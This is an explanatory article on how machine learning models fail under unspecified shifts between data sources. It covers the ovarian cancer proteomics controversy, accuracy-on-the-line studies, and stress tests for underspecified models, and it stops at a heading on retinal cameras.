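# Stress-testing machine learning models against unspecified variation in their input sources

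## How inputs differ between sources, and what an ordinary test leaves out

A machine learning model learns a rule from examples and applies it to new inputs, which come from a source such as a hospital, scanner, camera, laboratory, device or data pipeline. Two sources rarely record the same thing in the same way, and a model that performs well on the sources in its training data often performs worse on others. Engineers can prepare for the differences they know about. The rest is unspecified variation, meaning changes in the inputs whose kind or size nobody stated before building the model. To find the failures it causes, developers run stress tests, which evaluate the model on inputs chosen to check a specific behaviour that routine testing does not cover. Most of the evidence comes from medical imaging, because hospitals record which site and scanner produced an image, but the same problem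 occurs with cameras, robots and business databases.

### A blood test for ovarian cancer

In an early case, Petricoin, Ardekani and colleagues ran blood serum through a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts molecules by their ratio of mass to charge (m/z) and gives an intensity at each of some 15,200 m/z values (*Use of proteomic patterns in serum to identify ovarian cancer*, 2002). A search algorithm compared samples from 50 women with ovarian cancer and 50 without, and found five m/z values whose intensities separated the two groups completely. The team then tested the pattern on 116 further samples without telling the operators the diagnoses. It correctly classified all 50 cancers, 18 of them at stage I, and 63 of the 66 women without cancer. Doctors find most ovarian cancers late, when about 35% of patients survive five years, against more than 90% at stage I, so a test this accurate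 would have mattered a great deal. According to *Lessons from controversy* (2005), an essay in the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute*, there were plans for a commercial screening test by early 2004, but doubts about reproducibility delayed them.

The doubts came largely from people who reanalysed the team's own data. In *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum*, Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004) examined three datasets that the team had posted online: the original, a second run of the same 216 samples on a different type of chip, and a third with 162 new cancer samples and 91 new controls. In the original data, 16 samples from women with benign disease closely resembled the second dataset, not the samples around them, which suggests that the laboratory changed its protocol partway through the first run. The five m/z values reported for the second dataset failed to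 separate cancers from controls in the third, although both used the same chip type. In the third dataset, the intensities at just two m/z values, 2.79 and 245.2, separated all 253 samples perfectly. Both values lie where the instrument registers noise, and Baggerly and colleagues saw no possible biological reason for a difference at 2.79. It is more likely that someone had processed the two groups of samples differently.

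Petricoin's group disputed this in *Proteomic Pattern Diagnostics*. According to Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007), in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*, the group argued that the laboratory had randomly mixed cases and controls on every chip, so the odd signals had to reflect real, if poorly understood, biology. Baggerly and colleagues replied that by December 2004 the project's own website described the third set of samples as not randomised. Another team had found 18 m/z values that separated cancers from controls in both the second and third datasets, which looked like reproducible biology. But 18 values picked at random did nearly as well on the third dataset, and 13 of the 18 chosen values reversed direction, so a marker higher in cancers in one dataset was higher in controls in the other.

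The original pattern may still have reflected some biology. When processing and diagnosis go together, the data cannot settle the matter either way, and Baggerly told the medical news outlet MDedge that proteomics "may very well work". The case does show that a masked set cannot expose a difference in processing that also runs through the training samples, as happens when both pass through the same laboratory in the same way. Baggerly and colleagues thought that the original split into training and validation samples should have been adequate, and only the later datasets revealed the problem.

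### Notation and types of shift

Write *z* for the true state of whatever a source records: a patient's anatomy, the proteins in a serum sample, the scene in front of a camera. Source *s* turns it into an input

x = m_s(z) + noise,

where m_s stands for everything the source does between the thing and the number. The model sees only *x*, and from it predicts a label *y*, such as a diagnosis. Amos Storkey uses nearly this form in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a collection that Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues edited in 2008. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, carried the idea into medicine by treating an image as an imperfect measurement of anatomy that nobody observes directly.

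In a scanner, m_s covers the hardware, the scanning protocol and the image reconstruction software. *RadEdit* (2023) reports that these alter resolution, contrast, the position of the patient and markings on the image. In a pathology laboratory, m_s includes the strength of the tissue stain. For a camera, it covers the lens, the exposure and the compression that discards fine detail. In business data, the measurement map includes joins, which match records from two tables. A failed join can fill a column with blanks, so the model receives different inputs about the same customers. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) warns that errors in input data can cancel the gains from a better algorithm.

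Dataset shift is any difference between the joint distribution of *x* and *y* in training and in use. Five kinds matter in what follows.

| Type | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition shift | The recording, m_s; the people or objects stay the same | A model built on scans from a 3-tesla research scanner goes to a clinic with 1.5-tesla machines |
| Population shift | Who or what the source records, P(z) | The research patients were mostly old, and the clinic's are younger |
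| Covariate shift | The distribution of inputs, P(x); the chance of each label for a given input stays the same | A smoking ban changes people's habits, but not the cancer risk that goes with a given habit |
| Label shift | The share of each label, P(y); inputs with a given label look the same as before | Spam becomes a larger part of incoming mail, but spam itself does not change |
| Concept shift | The chance of each label for a given input, P(y given x) | Two hospitals grade identical images on slightly different scales |

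Acquisition shift and population shift describe events in the world, while the other three terms describe which part of the joint distribution changes, so the two sets of terms do not match exactly. Papers often classify a change of scanner as covariate shift, as both *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) and *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) do. That is safe only if a given input still means the same thing. Suppose that a disease is present whenever *z* is below 50, that scanner A reports *z* exactly, and that scanner B reads 10 units low. A reading of 45 then means disease on scanner A but health on scanner B, where the true value is 55. Both P(x) and P(y given x) have changed, so a perfect rule for scanner A is wrong for scanner B. Storkey makes the general point that a change of measurement preserves the link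 between the label and the true state but not the link between the label and the observed input.

The inputs alone may not reveal why two sources differ. Suppose the average reading is 70 at one hospital and 65 at another. The second hospital's patients may have true values that are 5 units lower, or they may be just like the first hospital's patients but measured with a scanner that reads 5 units low. Both explanations give exactly the same distribution of *x*, so collecting more readings from the second hospital would not distinguish them. Adding 5 to every reading corrects the error if the scanner is faulty, but hides real illness if the patients are sicker.

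Separating differences between devices from differences between patients requires information beyond the readings, such as the patients' age and sex. Paired re-acquisition, which means recording the same person on both devices, is better, but many collections lack it. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) uses ABIDE, a pool of brain scans from autism research in which "site" combines the scanner, its settings and the people each centre recruited. Without repeat scans, its analysis can adjust only for recorded attributes. This limitation matters because earlier work with repeat scans, cited in the paper, found that equipment and recruitment each produced differences about as large as the effects of the psychiatric disorders under study.

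The type of shift also determines which corrections can work. If only the label shares change and the new shares are known, Bayes' rule gives the correction. For example, a model trained on data in which half the patients were ill might give a patient a probability of 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1. At a clinic where one patient in ten is ill, the prior odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of about 0.31. Concept shift has no comparably simple correction. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution to a change in annotation policy without assumptions about its cause, and expect that someone may have to relabel part of the data. *Automatic dataset shift identification* warns that corrections that work for acquisition shift fail when the prevalence of disease has changed instead.

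### Three degrees of "unspecified"

Variation can be unspecified to different degrees, and a method that copes with one degree may be useless against another.

1. **A new value of a known attribute.** Everyone knows that the scanner model matters, the training data contain three models, and the hospital buys a fourth. Testers can rehearse this by leaving one model out of training and testing on it, though the fourth may differ from the three in ways they do not differ from each other.
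2. **A known mechanism of unknown strength.** Cameras apply gamma correction, a fixed type of curve that brightens or darkens the mid-tones, and a single number sets its strength. A tester can sweep that number over a range. What the tester lacks is the range that cameras in the field will actually produce.
3. **A cause nobody thought of.** Here there is no attribute to leave out and no number to sweep. The ovarian data supply two candidates, the change of protocol in the middle of a run and a set of m/z values that matched the factory defaults of the instrument's software. Baggerly and colleagues later put the second down to a probable mistake in exporting the files.

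Listing more causes moves some of them from the third degree to the second or first, but it is hard to know when the list is long enough. For mass spectrometry, Baggerly and colleagues listed time, temperature, humidity, the instrument and the laboratory, and called their list "(very) incomplete". Castro and colleagues state that, for machine learning in general, nothing guarantees performance on modes of variation absent from the training data.

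### What the usual numbers measure

Developers normally judge a model on an ordinary test set, which is held-out data drawn at random from the same sources as the training data. Accuracy is the share of cases the model gets right. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the patients it gives a 0.9 probability of illness turn out to be ill.

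A model can do well on all of these without detecting any sign of disease. Suppose hospitals A and B contribute equal numbers of cases, and 90% of A's cases have the disease, compared with 10% of B's. This is a site–label association, which arises easily when one hospital is a referral centre and the other screens healthy people. The model learns only to recognise the hospital, perhaps from a marking in the corner of the image. It outputs 0.9 for every case from A and 0.1 for every case from B, and classifies anything above 0.5 as diseased. Hospital C then starts using the model. Half of C's cases have the disease, and its images carry the same kind of marking as A's.

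| Tested on | Accuracy | AUC | Predicted and observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of A and B | 90% | 0.90 | 0.9 and 90%; 0.1 and 10% |
| Hospital A alone | 90% | 0.50 | 0.9 and 90% |
| Hospital B alone | 90% | 0.50 | 0.1 and 10% |
| Hospital C | 50% | 0.50 | 0.9 and 50% |

The pooled AUC of 0.90 follows from the site mix. A random diseased case has a 0.9 probability of coming from A, and a random healthy case has the same probability of coming from B, so the model ranks the pair correctly 81% of the time. In another 18% of pairs, both cases come from the same hospital and tie. Ties count as half, so they add 9 points. The model is also perfectly calibrated on the random split. The marking is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the setting of use. A random split preserves it because both halves contain the same two hospitals in the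 same proportions. Computing AUC within each hospital reveals the problem, but this requires a record of which hospital each case came from. Hospital C could not easily notice the failure from its own records because its cases arrive without confirmed labels.

Real data show the same effect, though less starkly. *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data* (2019) pooled brain scans from two British collections, Cam-CAN and UK Biobank. Even after careful preprocessing, simple classifiers could identify which collection a scan came from with high accuracy. Accuracy on the pooled data was too high when the collections differed in their balance of men and women, but close to the single-site figure when the researchers matched them for age and sex. Models trained on one collection did worse on the other.

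Accuracy can also fall without a shortcut, because the proportion of patients who are ill differs between sites. Consider a model that correctly identifies 90% of diseased patients and 60% of healthy ones at every site. Its accuracy is 87% where nine patients in ten are ill and 63% where one in ten is, even if the scanner, the model and the appearance of the disease stay the same. Its AUC is the same at both sites. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that accuracy is among the most common metrics in comparative studies of medical image analysis, despite this dependence on prevalence, and argues that models need recalibrating after such a shift.

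A randomly split test set also lacks whatever the dataset's builders left out. Castro and colleagues give the example of curators who discard noisy or low-contrast scans during quality control. The test set then contains no such scans, but the model may well receive them in the clinic.

### Five responses

Researchers disagree about what to do. Some hold that, despite these faults, accuracy on familiar data remains a good guide to which model will do best elsewhere. Others answer that training is underspecified, meaning that one procedure can return many models with equal scores on ordinary tests but different behaviour at a new source. In their view, only stress tests can tell these models apart. A third group would first remove the source differences from the data, with tools such as ComBat, which adjusts each site's averages and spreads. A fourth wants a guarantee for the worst case over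 a whole range of shifts, without naming any of them. A fifth expects every test before deployment to miss something, so it keeps testing models in use. Much of the disagreement is empirical and concerns whether ordinary scores rank models correctly at new sources, whether simulated changes predict real failures, and whether a correction can remove the scanner's effects without also removing signs of disease. The rest concerns how many of the three degrees of unspecified variation a method can handle, and with what drawbacks.

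## The view that accuracy on familiar data is a good guide to accuracy elsewhere

People who trust ordinary accuracy expect a model to score lower at a new source than on its own test set, but they claim that if model A beats model B on familiar data, A will very probably beat B on unfamiliar data too. If they are right, a developer who wants the best model for an unknown hospital can pick the one with the best ordinary score. This method would work even for shifts whose causes nobody thought of, and it needs only a test that everyone runs anyway. The model in the previous section that recognised hospitals instead of disease shows that the claim can fail, but the first large measurements favoured it.

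### A second ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers use to compare image classifiers. They had tuned classifiers against the same test images for years, so the published scores might have depended heavily on those particular images. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by repeating the original procedure (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They again took candidate photographs from Flickr, uploaded during a similar period. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, picked the images that showed a given class from grids of 48 candidates. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who picked it became its selection frequency. The team included original test images among the candidates to estimate their selection frequencies too, then drew ten new images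 per class to match. The resulting 10,000 images are known as ImageNetV2. The team also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a smaller collection with ten classes.

Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The model with the best score on the original ImageNet test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Yet the order hardly changed. That model moved from first place to third, and the one in fourth place moved to first. ResNet-152, a widely used network, stayed 21st, and AlexNet, which dates from 2012, stayed 64th. A straight line described the relation well:

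new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 (in percentage points).

A slope above 1 means that each point gained on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new one. If later models had only adapted to the old test images, their gains should have been smaller on new ones. Recht and colleagues concede that repeated tuning could still have lowered every model's accuracy on the new test by the same amount, which this comparison would not detect.

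"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" attributes most of the drop in accuracy to small differences in how people select images. Three versions of the new test set came from the same pool of photographs, all correctly labelled. They differed in average selection frequency, the share of annotators who judged that an image matched its label. As this rose from 0.73 to 0.85 to 0.93, the average change in accuracy went from −11.8 points to −3.2 to +2.1. On all three versions, the relationship between models' original and new accuracy was close to linear. A team that followed a documented recipe and used the same photo source therefore reproduced the ranking of models but not their level of accuracy, and could not say what made the new images harder.

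Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Give each image a difficulty τ, and each classifier a skill *s*, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, to the accuracies on two such test sets gives two linear functions of *s*, so each is a linear function of the other. If both sets have σ = 1 and the second is harder by 0.5, a classifier with 80% accuracy on the first set gets about 69% on the second, and one with 90% gets about 82%. The better classifier loses fewer percentage points, as in the real data. The key assumption is that a single number describes each model's skill, so that all models find the same images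 hard.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same regularity under shifts larger than the mild one produced by rebuilding a test set. They evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. Each model was trained on one dataset, then tested on both ordinary and shifted data.

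The team plotted the two accuracies against each other on probit scales. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line between raw percentages can hold only over a limited range. The probit scale spaces 50%, 84% and 97.7% equally, at 0, 1 and 2. On this scale, the points fell much closer to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

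| Training data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Computer-rendered household objects | The same objects with altered lighting and texture | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photographs from some camera traps | Photographs from other camera traps | 0.881 for pretrained models; 0.536 for models trained from scratch |
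| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with random pixel noise | 0.44 |

Changing a network's size, stopping its training early or giving it less data moved it along the same line. Older theory did not predict this, because it bounds the gap between the two accuracies by the distance between the two distributions, and when that distance is large, nearly any pair of accuracies satisfies the bound. Miller and colleagues also cite concurrent work that found such lines in object detection, language processing and magnetic resonance imaging.

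Their theoretical model works with the inputs themselves. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is a list of *d* numbers scattered around yμ with standard deviation σ in every direction. At the new source, the centre μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the spread σ becomes γσ. Take a linear classifier whose weights θ have length 1. Its ordinary accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ). Working out its accuracy at the new source in the same way and taking probits gives

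Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + βθ·Δ/(γσ).

The first term is a line with the same slope for every classifier. The second is each classifier's departure from that line. It is small when *d* is large, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95% ordinary accuracy gets about 87% at the new source, and one with 80% gets about 72%.

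The line holds only if Δ, the change in the inputs, is independent of θ, what the classifier learned. A hospital marking violates this condition because the new hospital changes a feature that some classifiers rely on heavily and others rely on little, so their accuracies scatter. Miller and colleagues list related ways to break the line. An adversary may choose Δ after seeing the models, pretraining data may contain information about Δ, or the new source may change how the input values vary together. They tested the last of these on CIFAR-10, where noise that was independent from pixel to pixel gave the R² of 0.44 in the table, and noise with the same covariance as the images gave 0.93.

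### Effective robustness

If better ordinary accuracy already brings better accuracy under shift, a training method said to make models robust should raise accuracy under shift above what the line predicts. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy under shift minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its ordinary accuracy. Miller and colleagues credit this measure to earlier work by Taori and others.

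The ImageNetV2 line above predicts that a model scoring 80% on the original test will score 68.6% on the new one. If it actually scores 72%, its effective robustness is 3.4 points. A second model scores 85% on the original test and 74% on the new one. The line predicts 74.2%, so the second model's effective robustness is about zero, but it is still more accurate than the first on the new images.

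Making a model less accurate can also raise its effective robustness, as follows from a construction in Miller and colleagues. A CIFAR-10 model that scores 95% on the original test and 87.9% on the rebuilt one lies on the line that Recht and colleagues fitted. Replacing one in ten of its answers with a random guess lowers its scores to 86.5% and 80.1%. But the line predicts only 73.5% on the rebuilt test for a model that scores 86.5% on the original, so the model has gained 6.6 points of effective robustness. Effective robustness therefore means little unless both accuracies are reported with it.

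According to Miller and colleagues, earlier studies had tried data augmentation, adversarial training and several other methods on ImageNetV2 and the satellite images, and none improved on standard training. Pretraining on other data sometimes helped. Networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from the other networks on the camera-trap photographs, but on the satellite images they only moved further up the same line. Miller and colleagues suspect that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new camera positions but add little when every picture is taken from overhead.

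### Agreement between models when labels are missing

Drawing the line requires labelled data from the new source, which a hospital that has just installed a model rarely has. In *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), Baek, Jiang and colleagues proposed measuring how often two neural networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. They found that wherever accuracy followed a line, agreement between pairs of networks did too. As *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) explains, the two lines have approximately the same slope and intercept, so a developer can fit the line to agreement and then use it to estimate accuracy.

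Suppose, for example, that one pair of networks agrees on 80% of familiar images and 68% of new ones, and another pair agrees on 95% and 87%. When these rates are plotted on probit scales, the line through the two points gives a predicted accuracy of about 80% on the new images for a network that is 90% accurate on familiar ones. In practice, a developer would use many pairs.

The survey notes that neither line holds under every shift. Shortcuts are an obvious danger, because networks that had all learned the hospital marking in the earlier example would agree perfectly even at hospital C, and their agreement would not reveal that they were failing there.

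### Tissue slides from another hospital

Camelyon17 is the clearest exception among the shifts that Miller and colleagues studied, and also the most relevant to medical sites. In this collection of breast cancer tissue images, the model must determine whether a patch contains tumour. The test images come from a hospital that contributed no training data, and the shift arises largely from differences in staining and imaging. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar data scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, so random variation between runs does not fully explain it. Strong data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images, reduced the spread considerably. Miller and colleagues wondered whether close similarity between patches from the same slide or hospital contributed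 to it. In a simulation on CIFAR-10, filling the test set with near-copies of fewer images increased the spread.

In 2023 Teney, Lin and colleagues reported in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that, on the same slides, models with higher ordinary accuracy could do systematically worse at the new hospital. This is worse than scatter, which would only make ordinary accuracy uninformative. They took ten pretrained networks, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten random seeds for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, further passes raised ordinary accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The pattern became much clearer when they added models trained with a special method that pushed them to rely on different features. They also found inverse relations on four of five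 further datasets, one of which tests how well a language model sorts paper abstracts from a later period by subject.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the pattern because they compared different architectures trained in the standard way, which tend to behave alike. When the team plotted only the models with ten passes and pooled all ten networks, the downward slopes vanished and the points formed a vertical smear.

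Some of these models came from a method designed to produce unusual ones, and the conjecture in Miller and colleagues covers only standard training, so a supporter of the line can fairly object to using those models as evidence against it. But standard training also showed the decline, though over a narrow range of ordinary accuracy. Developers also routinely decide when to stop training, usually by looking at ordinary accuracy.

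The correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy elsewhere can turn negative for more than one reason. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to reverse it.

### Whether the benchmarks can detect shortcuts

If shortcuts are common, it is odd that accuracy elsewhere rises with accuracy on familiar data in so many datasets. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the datasets seldom change the shortcuts enough to hurt accuracy.

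Suppose one model reads the anatomy and is right 80% of the time at any hospital, while a second reads only a marking that matches the diagnosis in 90% of cases at the training hospitals. The second model is more accurate at those hospitals, and it remains more accurate, by 85% to 80%, at a new hospital where the marking matches in 85% of cases. At another new hospital, where the marking matches in half of cases, the second model is 30 points less accurate than the first. A benchmark built from the first new hospital would therefore make accuracy on familiar data look like a good guide to accuracy elsewhere, and make the shortcut look like a strength.

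The paper derives conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a shortcut, and finds that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* explains that the shortcut's link with the label must reverse at the new source, or become much weaker relative to noise. Colored MNIST meets this condition by design. *OoD Bench* (2022) describes how the dataset's makers coloured handwritten digits red or green so that colour goes with the label in training and the link flips in testing. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited the leading benchmarks and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break old associations. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen objects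 to the field's tendency to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use.

Miller and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They wrote that not all shifts have linear trends, and that selecting models by ordinary accuracy is justified only if the trend holds for the shifts that matter. They added that linear trends tend to appear for whole families of shifts, so a developer who has seen one under a particular shift may reasonably expect the same under similar shifts.

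The 2025 argument also leaves a defence of this view unanswered. The camera-trap and satellite benchmarks record changes that really happened. If those changes left most shortcuts intact, perhaps many moves to a new source do the same, and ordinary accuracy is then a good guide more often than not. A benchmark chosen because it breaks shortcuts measures how badly a model does when they break, but not how often they break. However, an average over benchmarks is of little help to a developer choosing a model for one particular hospital, since neither the line nor the ordinary score shows whether the shortcuts will hold there.

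### What pooled scores hide

A line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on new data may fit a whole dataset but not every group within it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for groups of images on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse. For each dataset, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models and recorded which images from the new source each model classified correctly. They then used an optimisation procedure, OODSelect, to choose a subset of those images, of a given size, on which accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with accuracy on familiar data. They checked the result on models that were not used in the search.

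In the most striking case, models were trained on four public collections of chest X-rays to detect whether an image shows any abnormality, then tested on a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. The correlation between the models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on MIMIC-CXR was 0.86 over all 71,433 test images, but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000 (77%). The size of the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower varied greatly among the other datasets.

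| New source | Images or comments | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a fifth collection | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments about other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs from a new camera trap | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches, after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

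A trend can reverse in three-quarters of a dataset and still hold overall. Suppose, for illustration, that a 10-point rise in ordinary accuracy goes with a 2-point loss on the 77% and a 20-point gain on the other 23%. Overall accuracy then rises by about 3 points. A negative correlation need not mean a large loss, because correlation measures the direction of a trend and how closely the models follow it, but not how steep it is.

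A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so the controls are important. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the selected subsets are not simply the hard or mislabelled cases. The final check used separate models, which shows that the pattern extends to other models, but it used the same images, so the next 55,000 patients might not divide in the same way. The selected X-rays also do not form a neat clinical group. Better models did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, but one such category made up 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set, a difference too small to help a hospital decide which patients to worry about.

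Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in their preprint that the positive correlation "is often an artifact" of pooling different kinds of example, but softened this slightly to "can be" in the abstract published at the NeurIPS conference. The dispute is also partly about how strong a correlation must be to count as a line, and these researchers count any above 0.3. The chest X-ray correlation of 0.86 corresponds to an R² of about 0.74, far below the 0.996 for ImageNetV2. Ordinary accuracy was therefore a weaker guide for these X-rays than the early ImageNet results would have suggested, even before anyone split the data.

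### Newer evidence

Much of this argument still rests on older networks. The 2025 search for hidden subsets used image models from VGG, a 2014 network, to vision transformers, and text models from BERT to GPT-2. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), which studies language models, starts from the rising trend between in-domain and shifted performance. It calls the shared effect of in-domain performance a "trivial" source of correlation between two shifted tests, removes that effect statistically, and then tests whether a model that does better than expected on one shifted test also does so on another. What remains resembles effective robustness, and a model could have it on one shift but not on another.

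Ordinary accuracy is an even poorer guide to a related ability, recognising unfamiliar inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 56 image classifiers using a range of methods for detecting inputs unlike the training data. Up to an accuracy of 76.2%, that of a standard ResNet-50 network, more accurate classifiers detected such inputs better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08. The most accurate model a hospital can buy may therefore not be the best at flagging scans from a machine that was not represented in its training data.

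## The view that models with equal scores must be stress-tested

The lines in the previous section compare models whose ordinary accuracy varies widely, but a developer about to release a model usually chooses between versions with almost the same score. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue that such versions can behave very differently on data from a new source, so the developer must test directly for the behaviour the application needs. Their evidence covers photographs, medical images, text, health records and genetics.

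### Underspecification

Let F be the set of models that a given design could produce, for example every possible setting of a network's weights. The ordinary risk of a model f in F is its average loss on data from the training distribution P:

R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

Let F* be the set of models in F whose risk is close to the lowest achievable. In the 2022 journal version, D'Amour and colleagues define a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a model. A pipeline is underspecified if it can return many different members of F*. These models all get the same score on the ordinary test set, so which one the developer gets depends on arbitrary details such as the starting weights.

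A model of an epidemic shows how this happens even when the model is exactly right. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate this growth rate, but not β and D separately. For example, the rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. Yet about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and under 5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data, the starting value of D determined the forecast.

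Some failures at a new source have a different cause. Dermatologists sometimes draw in ink around a lesion they think is cancerous, and the ink may reflect things they knew that the photograph does not show. If so, any model with the lowest possible risk on such photographs must use the ink, and all the best models will fail on photographs without it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. In an underspecified problem, the image contains enough information to get the answer without a shortcut such as the ink, and some members of F* rely on the shortcut while others ignore it.

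The distinction affects whether a remedy lowers ordinary accuracy. Removing the ink from the training photographs would lower it, but a constraint that only rules out the bad members of F* need not. In a preliminary check on a model that predicts kidney injury, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time stamps from the inputs, and ordinary performance stayed the same.

### The seed-variation protocol

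To find out whether a pipeline is underspecified, D'Amour and colleagues train it repeatedly:

1. Fix the training data, the architecture and all the settings.
2. Train several copies, changing only the random seed, a number that determines such things as the starting weights and the order of the training examples.
3. Confirm that the copies have nearly equal scores on the ordinary test set, so that all of them plausibly belong to F*.
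4. Run every copy on a stress test, and compare the spread of scores with the spread on the ordinary test.

If all the copies' scores drop by the same amount, the cause is probably structural. If the scores spread out, the pipeline does not determine that behaviour. The researchers then check that the spread is large, that ordinary scores do not predict which copies do well, and that the copies differ systematically, not just by chance. The protocol can detect underspecification but tends to understate it, because the seed is only one of many arbitrary choices, which also include batch size and the optimisation algorithm.

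Stress tests come in three kinds. A stratified test divides an existing test set by some attribute, such as skin type, and scores the model on each part. A shifted test draws its data from a different distribution, for example by using a new camera or adding blur. A contrastive test changes one input in a way that should either preserve the answer or change it predictably, and compares the model's outputs before and after.

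The kidney model shows that a contrastive test can reveal differences an average score could hide. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks on hospital records to predict acute kidney injury within 48 hours. They then moved each patient's test records to a different time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. In response, two networks that differed only in their seed each changed many decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times. The researchers acknowledge that kidney function does vary somewhat over the day, so the time shift was not wholly irrelevant to the answer.

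### Blurred and pixelated photographs

For their largest image experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned (trained further on a new task) 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. The shifted tests included ImageNet-C, which corrupts the original test photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets, both in percentage points.

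| Test photographs | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Accuracy varied more than 20 times as much between copies of ResNet-50 on pixelated photographs as on the originals. A copy's accuracy on the originals did not noticeably predict how well it did on the corrupted photographs.

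These results are compatible with accuracy on the line. BiT has the better ordinary score and beats ResNet-50 on pixelated photographs by 36 points, whereas a ResNet-50 copy two standard deviations above average gains only about 5. Ordinary accuracy is therefore enough to choose the better architecture here, but not the better copy. The copies' ordinary scores differed by no more than random errors on the test images would produce. With so little real difference in ordinary accuracy, the lack of correlation among copies is not very surprising.

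### A new retinal camera

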